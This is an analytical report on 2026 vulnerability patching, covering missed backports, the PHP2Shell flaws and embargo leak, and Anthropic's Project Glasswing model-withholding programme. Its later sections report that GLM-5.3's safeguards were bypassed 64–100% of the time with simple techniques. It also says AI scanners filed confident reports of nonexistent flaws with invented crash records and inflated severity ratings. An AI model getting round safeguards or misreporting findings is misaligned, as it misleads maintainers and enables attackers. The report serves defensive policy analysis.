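Sometimes a software owner can't install a fix that its developers have already written. Most open-source projects develop their code in a main copy and periodically publish numbered releases for people to use, and a project may support several releases at once. When maintainers fix a flaw in the main copy, they also have to copy the change into each supported release, a step called *backporting*. If they forget, everyone who uses the latest release remains exposed.

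Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, uses automation to look for security fixes that were never copied to older supported releases. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he says his search has returned thousands of results, including serious flaws in well-known projects. The maintainers usually know they are fixing a security problem. But only they know which releases they still support, so backporting is largely manual, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger backporting, but nobody applies it or the automation fails.

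Attackers can also read the main copy, where the note attached to a fix often cites the identifier of a security advisory. Nisimi found his most serious cases through these identifiers. When a fix is not backported, attackers can therefore learn where the flaw is while users have nothing to install. Nisimi does not say how many of the thousands are easy to attack, so his total is better evidence that the problem is common than of how much harm it does.

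Missing backports can also distort measurements of lag. If researchers stop counting when the fix enters the main copy of the code, they will record a short development lag for a flaw that is still open in every release. An owner who promptly installs each new version will seem fully patched but will still have the flaw.

### More flaws, few of them attacked

The number of software flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. In September experts expected about 96,000 for the year. The count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*. They also report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said in November that the flood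 of patches might have peaked.

But attackers never use most published flaws. Google found 127 that attackers exploited in 2025, out of just under 50,000 published, or roughly one in 400. In the first eight months of 2026 it found 141, a broadly similar share of a much larger total. Counting publications therefore overstates how fast the danger is growing, because publications more than doubled while exploited flaws per month rose by about 70%, from 10.5 to 18.

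Rapid7, which considers only serious flaws, puts the exploited share at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Much of that increase probably comes from changes in what Rapid7 could confirm, because it counted just seven exploited flaws in 2022, a year in which Google counted at least 60 zero-days alone. Security Point Break cites a count by the security company Recorded Future of 161 flaws exploited in the first half of 2025, already more than Google found in the whole year. All these figures are minimums, because some attacks go unnoticed and others have yet to happen. Still, the share of flaws that attackers use soon after publication seems to be around 1% or less.

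This makes prioritizing patches very worthwhile. A company might have 10,000 open flaws, of which attackers will use 30, and enough staff to fix 1,000. If it picks at random, it can expect to fix three of the 30. If it follows a ranking that puts 24 of the 30 in the first 1,000, it fixes eight times as many with the same work. Almost all of its patches still go to flaws that nobody would have attacked, but that is reasonable when no one can tell in advance exactly which flaws matter.

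Internet-facing systems belong near the top of such a ranking. Network-edge and security devices accounted for 14% of the flaws exploited in 2026, according to Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Flaws in CISA's catalogue also deserve priority, although a listing generally means that someone has already been attacked. Official severity ratings may become less useful. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, warns that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a company that always patches the minor ones last could leave a route into its systems open.

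Because attacks are rare, 100,000 published flaws do not amount to 100,000 emergencies. That rarity is a weaker excuse for slow patching, since Verizon's figures concern flaws that attackers were already using, and organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of those.

### How much of the change is due to AI

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. It describes attackers using language models to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware, but concludes that 2025 was not the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". The timing is consistent with this view, since most of the fall in mean time-to-exploit had happened by 2023, and Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data come from before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

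Evidence of AI's involvement is stronger in 2026. In April deSouza wrote that Google had seen attackers using language models to develop exploits, and sellers advertising such tools on underground forums. In May Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing computers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google's evidence included a severity score in the code that the model had apparently made up. The criminals had planned a mass attack, but their own mistakes probably interfered with it, and the tool's maker has since released a patch.

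Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) goes further and concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Its evidence is more direct for discovery than for exploitation, where Google's researchers say only that attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and turn a patch into an exploit. The monthly counts are consistent with this. Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 2.5 to 7. But a larger supply of published flaws could also produce such a rise, even if attackers didn't use AI. Zero-days then jumped to 22 in August, but one month is too short to show a trend.

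The BeyondTrust flaw shows more clearly one way AI can add to the danger. An AI agent built by the company Hacktron AI found the flaw without human direction, so defenders learned of it sooner. Six groups of attackers exploited it within a week of its disclosure, before many owners could be expected to have patched their systems. Google treats such cases as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

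If attackers continue to shift towards flaws that already have a patch, mean time-to-exploit could start to rise again, because each such attack has a positive time-to-exploit even if it comes only a day after the patch. The rising mean would look like good news for defenders even though the number of attacks was growing. Unlike with zero-days, owners can prevent these attacks altogether by patching fast enough.

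## The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language for building web pages, and by some estimates it runs more than 70% of all sites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many owners took their sites offline as a precaution before the fixes came out. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published on the day of the release by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers.

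### From first signs to release

In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems it found, a developer noticed signs of another. PHP limits the memory that each web request may use, and a request that reached the limit at the wrong moment could leave half-built data that PHP would later treat as complete. Project members discussed a possible attack, but nobody found a way to carry it out. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

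On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began a new audit through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to use the flaw to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. The security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. The Foundation says that from 11 August the fix was the top priority for everyone it paid to work on security.

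Alexandre Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, supplies most of the later dates. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, lists when the team opened a formal advisory, proposed a fix and finished it. The Foundation dates the first signs only to 2024, so the first stage has a range:

| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signs to a demonstrated attack | 2024 | 11 August 2026 | 588–953 |
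| Demonstrated attack to advisory | 11 August | 27 August | 16 |
| Advisory to proposed fix | 27 August | 25 September | 29 |
| Proposed fix to final version | 25 September | 18 October | 23 |
| Final version to release | 18 October | 21 October | 3 |

The 71 days after Calif's report are at most 11% of the time since the first signs. If Calif's exploit was the first, those 71 days are also the whole development lag, because a lag starts only when someone can use the flaw. Because of the earlier delay, PHP missed the chance to release a fix in 2025, before the hazard became usable, when owners could have installed it at an ordinary pace.

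Daubois traces the flaw's mechanism back to PHP 5.3, released in 2009, though he has seen no demonstrated attack on versions that old.

### Why the fix stalled

The security team had several possible fixes in 2024, but worried that each would break existing software, create new ways to knock a site offline, or require changes to so many third-party extensions that coordinating them seemed impossible. These fears were reasonable, because nearly every request to a PHP site passes through the affected code, and the eventual fix changed 390 files.

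The team also made decisions by consensus. Suppose five developers are choosing among three fixes, and each fix has one determined opponent. Under consensus, none is released, even if every developer would prefer at least two of them to doing nothing. A majority vote would settle on one. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", blames the decision process and a lack of resources, and says the team has begun moving towards majority decisions.

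Few people understood this part of PHP well enough to change it, and they had other work. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the release, describes the people who handle PHP's security as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

Without a known route to a serious attack, it was easy to keep putting the decision off. Each fix had known drawbacks and only a hypothetical benefit, while other flaws already had a clear impact. Calif's report demonstrated a serious attack, and the team proposed a fix 45 days later. The demonstration probably mattered most, since the technical trade-offs hadn't changed. But PHP also had more people by then. The Foundation had set up a second security team in May and hired Daubois in July, and its funding allowed several developers to work on the fix full time.

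AI's share of the discovery is harder to determine. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif credited another researcher with first finding the flaw and developing an exploit. PHP had also been scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the alarm came only in August. The discovery seems better described as the work of skilled people using strong models than as the work of a model alone.

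AI-assisted research has also added to the team's workload. Between 1 July and the October release, the team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports, about one a day, that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes each decision.

### The leak and Chainguard's early builds

The PHP project publishes source code, but most site owners get their working copy from someone else. Makers of operating systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat package the code, and other suppliers build on those packages. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation explains in an interview that a fix has to pass through all of them (Barnes 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). These suppliers therefore received the fix early, under embargo. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also prepared rules that could block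 attacks on sites whose owners hadn't yet patched.

Close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo. If each had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, compared with under 10% for ten vendors.

The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release on 22 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their official identifiers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. The posts included the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. The person who posted the news on a forum said they were unaware of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

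PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day but did not publish at once, because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it. At about 20:00 UTC, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes it sped up other people's work on attack code.

Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software packages, then published PHP images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, a little over six hours before the coordinated release was due at 14:00. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed between Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, and Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member who says he wrote its statement.

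Lorenc gives three reasons for the early release: Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, a lot was already public, and several security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use by the night of 20 October. He says the disclosure guidelines permit early release in that situation, that he notified the group immediately, and that anyone could download the fixed builds, including non-customers.

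Adermann replies that the vendors had reported "people probing, trying to exploit", but that nobody had reported a successful exploit by the time of the release. He also says that the group had repeatedly reviewed the embargo as news came in, and that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. The Foundation complains that attackers could work out the flaw from Chainguard's builds while everyone else was still waiting for the fix.

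The two men disagree less about what happened than about what counts as exploitation. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the public notice in which PHP reserved the right to release earlier if "evidence of active exploitation" appeared. Attempts on real servers might meet that test. However, the notice left the decision to PHP's own team, and Lorenc made it himself. His statement that he notified the group could be true even if nobody consulted the PHP team beforehand. Neither man says exactly who was notified, or when.

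Barnes sides with Adermann, and objects that someone is always probing, so if probing ended an embargo, no embargo would last. That is a good argument against Lorenc's third reason, but it doesn't address the first. If attackers could find the flaw in a night, they learned little from Chainguard's builds, and some users got protection six hours sooner. Otherwise, the builds gave attackers a considerable head start on everyone who had kept the embargo. Chainguard could not know which was true, and the harm from a wrong guess would have fallen mostly on other people's users, which is a strong reason to leave such decisions to the group.

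### Attempts and successful attacks

Reports seem to conflict on when attacks began. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. The Foundation had identified no functional exploit in circulation when it published the fix.

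All of these can be true, because an attempt can fail. The attempt on 17 October suggests that knowledge of the flaw had spread before the public leak. Whoever made the attempt might have found the flaw independently, heard about it from one of the vendors, or been a researcher running a test.

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports suspicious requests to honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to record attacks, from nine internet addresses over the first 48 hours. Four sent requests that resembled an attack on the memory flaw, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch, though OffSeq has lower confidence in that group. The other five used a more distinctive technique, which OffSeq had not seen in the six weeks before 20 October. Their first attempt came at 16:21 UTC on 21 October, more than two hours after the release.

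OffSeq's decoys could not be broken into, so they can't show whether any of these attacks would have worked. Some of the attack code in circulation would not have worked. Dusch told Barnes that several of the supposed exploits he checked ran only on a specially modified copy of PHP. Calif had a working exploit, and Lorenc says Chainguard built another, but both companies were helping to fix the flaw.

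A 4 November headline in Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the exploit as ravaging servers. The attack records above don't support that, because they show attempts but no confirmed break-in.

The time-to-exploit for PHP2Shell is therefore −4 days if Amazon's attempt counts as an attack, but these records give no figure if only a confirmed break-in counts.

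### Was the alarm excessive?

Two days after the October patches, PHP's developers disclosed a related flaw but left its fix for a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). On 19 November PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which remained because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so owners who had patched promptly in October had to patch again. For that flaw, the time from Calif's report to a full fix was closer to 100 days than 71.

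By December some people wondered whether the security industry had overreacted. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether "Black October" was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The disruption was real. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October.

The best evidence for an overreaction is the lack of confirmed break-ins. Some warnings were also wrong. Daubois found that rumours had put the severity score at 10.0 instead of 9.2, and that the most repeated advice applied only to the less discussed of the two flaws. Calif and the other reporters had demonstrated a complete attack on one common PHP setup with default settings. On other setups, either an attack depended on the application or nobody had completed one.

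But Daubois also thinks the people who panicked were right about how bad the flaw was. The alarm may have helped keep attacks from spreading by prompting owners to patch quickly, close their sites or rely on the new firewall rules.

Unpatched servers offer a partial test of how hard the attack was to use, since their owners did not respond to the alarm. There were probably a great many of these servers. Greig cites a count by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 used versions that PHP no longer supports, and only 85,000 used the newest releases available before the emergency. Cisco's security group Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Attackers with an easy-to-use and reliable exploit would therefore still have had plenty of targets in late October. That suggests the attack was harder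 to use widely than many people feared, although firewall rules protected some of those servers and some break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

In hindsight, closing a site also looks like a worse decision than it was. Suppose a business loses £10,000 for each day offline, and a break-in would cost it £2 million. Closing for a day is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a break-in by more than 0.5 percentage points. On the morning of 21 October, a video of a working attack was circulating and there was no official patch, so few owners could have ruled out a risk of that size. Staying offline for a week would have been much harder to justify, especially once a patch was available.

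Total exposure depends more on the large number of neglected servers than on the six hours that Chainguard and the Foundation argued about. PHP's team helped coordinate fixes for some versions it no longer supported, which probably helped more than a slightly earlier release would have.

### What a rumour gives away

An embargo works only if people outside it are unlikely to find the flaw before the fix comes out. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for AI agents to find it. He cites an incident involving cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs written in OCaml.

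Lorenc gives a similar account. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Lorenc says, Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details on Saturday and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

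The tip seems to have contained very little technical information. Anyone could have given a model the same prompt without hearing a rumour. The tip gave Chainguard a reason to spend the night on PHP and some confidence that there was something to find. Attackers have good reason to search software as popular as PHP anyway, so this flaw might not have stayed secret much longer even without a leak. A rumour should make more difference for a less widely used program such as cohttp, which few attackers would otherwise think of searching.

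Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Chainguard all found the flaw within 66 days. At the rediscovery rate Ablon measured for secret flaws, the chance of an outsider finding one during a 71-day embargo would be only about 1%. The PHP discoveries are not a fair sample, because Calif's audit came through an OpenAI programme and Chainguard had a tip. Even so, planning an embargo today around Ablon's figure would be rash.

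The events of 20 October count against the strongest version of Madhavapeddy's argument. The identifiers were public for 23 hours before the release, and many people knew that PHP had a critical flaw, yet the Foundation found no working exploit among the code in circulation. Finding a flaw with AI may be much quicker than building an attack that works on other people's servers, at least for those without Chainguard's tools and staff. But any attackers who did succeed would have had good reason to keep it secret.

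If rumours are this useful to attackers, even a warning to users carries a risk. PHP's notice on 20 October told owners to prepare for an urgent update, but it also confirmed which software was worth searching for flaws. The identifiers had already leaked by then, so the notice probably did little extra harm. Without a leak, developers would have to weigh giving owners more hours to prepare against giving attackers more time to search.

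The risk that someone else will rediscover a flaw is also a reason to keep embargoes short, but PHP's developers needed most of their 71 days to change code that nearly every site depends on, and they still missed something. Publishing in half the time could have given attackers a clear description of the flaws while site owners had only a worse patch.

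## Project Glasswing, a model withheld while defenders patched

PHP's developers had to fix their flaw when other people already had models that could find it. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give the makers of important software a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, mostly builders and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

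### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why a head start of this kind can only be temporary. Each new best model costs more to train than the last, so few companies can build one. But matching a given level of performance soon gets much cheaper, as it did for GPT-3, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A government worried about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would therefore have to watch more people every year.

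Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch just a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner concludes that permanent restriction would be intrusive and ineffective. She proposes making the most of the *adaptation buffer*, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers can't yet do it.

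Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new model private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier, but the extra time helps only if defenders use it. Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short, for example if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Anthropic kept the model private. In May 2026 it explained that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that releasing one without them would make attacks on flawed software far cheaper for almost anyone. Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar models soon, so it was delaying the danger and did not claim to prevent it.

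### From candidate to patch

Besides giving the model to partners, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in them that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

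Anthropic also publishes totals for flaws of every severity, which are much larger. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones, for 2 November:

| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
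| Checked | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Each row is not simply a subset of the one before, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked. These account for 175 of the 530 serious flaws reported by May, so only about 355 of the reported flaws had been checked. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, more than twice the number of checked flaws that had reached maintainers.

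Anthropic gives three reasons for the small number of patches in May. Maintainers had only had a short time to respond, and people who find flaws usually allow 90 days before publishing them. Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. The reports were also adding work for maintainers who already had too much.

The first of these, shortage of time, was evidently not the main problem. By the November count, 164 days had passed since 22 May, so every report made by that date was well past the 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 known patches had gone to those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch. Some of them were duplicates or needed no fix, though, and Anthropic has probably missed other patches.

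Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of known patches by about 23. Reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers seem to have fixed the serious flaws first, since in May they had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them and about 2% of the rest.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws in their own software between April and July, and Anthropic thinks its survey missed many more. It is unclear how many of these the partners fixed, but individual results are encouraging. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

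### Maintainers' time

Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. The true average is probably longer, because the figure can include only flaws that had already been patched. In May, Anthropic had been scanning for only a few months, so the slowest fixes were missing. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

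Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI tools at first produced confident reports of nonexistent flaws, with invented crash records. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports. Later the reports became much better, but they kept arriving in large numbers.

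Better reports take longer to handle, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to investigate a plausible claim. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. AI tools are good at finding bugs but weak at judging whether a bug endangers anyone. Several people may also run the same tool and report the same bug, and few of them send a fix.

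Suppose a maintainer has two days a week for security and needs a day to assess each report. If three reports arrive every week, the backlog will keep growing, even if fixes take no time. Tools that write patches automatically would do little for this maintainer unless they also made assessment faster.

Maintainers bear much higher costs than finders. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time, about 400 times as much as the scan. He lists more than two dozen projects with too many reports, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, and points out that the number of reports is growing much faster than the number of maintainers.

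Companies that own the software they scan can patch flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, which does not require a volunteer to receive a confidential report, judge it and accept a change.

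Anthropic has since tried to help maintainers as well as send them reports. In August it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits pay for computing, but maintainers are mostly short of people who know the code.

### How long the buffer lasted

On 2 June Anthropic forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Z.ai had one within three months, when it released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded on 29 September that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived".

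GLM-5.3 came with weak safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A maintainer needs about two weeks to fix one serious flaw.

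The buffer lasted between 116 and 146 days, counted from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to the release of the first comparable model that anyone could download.

Models on their developers' own servers reached a wider group of users more gradually. In August, customers could have Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code and send them the results, but they could not use the model directly. By October, Anthropic offered vetted security teams three levels of access to its newer models. In a test of 50 cyber tasks, its safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt on every task for unvetted users. They blocked 46 tasks for teams approved for defensive work and none for teams approved to carry out simulated attacks, for whom the model completed 34. A comparably skilled model on a company's servers therefore need not end the buffer, provided the safeguards work as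 well on real attackers as they did in Anthropic's test.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity vary partly because researchers count from different dates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts back from October, which points to closed models from March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting between the two models' release dates would give a shorter lag of four to five months.

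The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap between release dates. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, four to seven months behind the best closed models, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it found for most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The next buffer of this kind will probably also last about half a year or less, unless closed models improve in ways that are harder to copy.

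That is too short for patching at the usual pace. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April and the developers had taken the customary 90 days to fix it, the patch would have come out on 6 July. Verizon found a median of 43 days for installing patches, so a typical organisation would have finished on 18 August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A flaw reported in late May would not have been patched before the buffer ended unless its developers or users moved faster than usual.

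Most of the open-source findings were still unpatched when the buffer ran out. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded Anthropic's totals in early September as 26,153 candidates and 421 known patches. Attackers with GLM-5.3 could in principle search the same projects for the remaining flaws, but they would not necessarily find the ones Anthropic found, and many of the candidates are harmless or false positives.

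GLM-5.3 also makes a published fix more dangerous until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the model on security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaw from a fix and built an attack that could read the files of anyone who loaded a malicious web page. It did this for six recent releases. A project that fixes hundreds of flaws with a model like Mythos Preview therefore also gives attackers hundreds of fixes to work from.

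No obvious disaster has followed the end of the buffer. Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. This is modest reassurance at best, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used and a month is not long to prepare a major attack.

### Doubts about the data and the model

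Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account from the start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and suspected a problem with the data. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

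The shortage of maintainers is an ordinary explanation for the low patch count, and Stenberg's account independently supports it. Keeping unfixed flaws secret is also normal. Anthropic's published hashes stop it from quietly changing its findings later, but they don't show that a flaw is real or serious.

The sceptics have a good case that the flaws were less serious than claimed. By May, the outside firms had confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62% of the flaws they had checked. Garrity looked at published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, and found that Claude had put 91.5% in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, of which only one was confirmed as a flaw.

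Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's figure for confirmed flaws, now 94.2%, includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The figure covers only findings that the firms reviewed, whereas most of the November reports went to maintainers without that review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 reports that curl received from a scanner Anthropic launched in October. The project decided that 19 were not security flaws, accepted six as minor and had yet to assess nine. If maintainers rejected the same share of all unchecked reports in both May and November, the backlog would be smaller but would still have tripled.

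VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, goes too far in some of its other criticisms. It compares the 217 fixes listed in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a staggering failure, but Anthropic had not reported most of those candidates to anyone, so nobody had had a chance to fix them. VulnCheck also takes some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed, but by Anthropic's definition these are bugs it had found twice itself. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them is better evidence of harm from delay. The mismatch between 217 fixes in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard supports Schneier's complaint about the data.

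VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or just under half a percent, which is in line with the usual rate for published flaws. This gives little reason to think these flaws were exceptionally dangerous, but it is almost no evidence of what attackers would have done with the model itself.

Schneier had complained of lacking data on Mythos Preview, and a commenter on his post replied that without it he couldn't know the model was no better than others. Some outsiders had tested the model, however. It was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks. AISI later counted it among the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, so Anthropic did not keep a large lead for long.

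Schneier has a better case if the claim concerns only finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that models already on general sale could find large numbers of them, and VulnCheck reports that another company, AISLE, found and helped fix a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Mythos Preview seems to have stood out more for turning flaws into working exploits. That supports withholding it, because attackers need an exploit, while maintainers can often fix a flaw without one.

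### Defenders left outside, and the cost of waiting

Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American companies with good security teams. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, points to the hospitals, utilities and port authorities that were not among them. Such organisations spend little on security and have often been safe only because human attackers were scarce, so cheap AI attacks could put them at risk.

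Anthropic responded partly by extending the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It also chose partners for their reach, estimating that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner fixes its software, a hospital outside the programme benefits once it installs the update. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it doesn't help with software that only the hospital uses, or protect a hospital that doesn't install updates. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need access to the most advanced tools.

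Ee and Kraprayoon also list a buffer's drawbacks for everyone else. Delaying a model delays its benefits, including ones that could save lives. Keeping it private makes the developer's claims hard to verify, and it divides organisations into those with the best AI and those without. They still support managed access, as long as someone uses the time to build tools that weaker defenders can operate. They compare a buffer without such work to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which held off the disease for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had received an effective vaccine.

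Nobody has measured these losses for Glasswing, and the objections partly offset one another. If Schneier is right that Mythos Preview was no better than models anyone could buy, the excluded hospitals lost very little. If it was much better, they lost more, but an immediate release would also have helped attackers more. The public could still use Anthropic's other models, so for about five months it lost only the advantage Mythos Preview had over them.

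Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in late June that downloadable models had already made the restriction pointless. That was premature, because GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of AISI's main 32-step simulated attack, which Mythos Preview had completed. Two months later, with GLM-5.3 available, the argument was much stronger.

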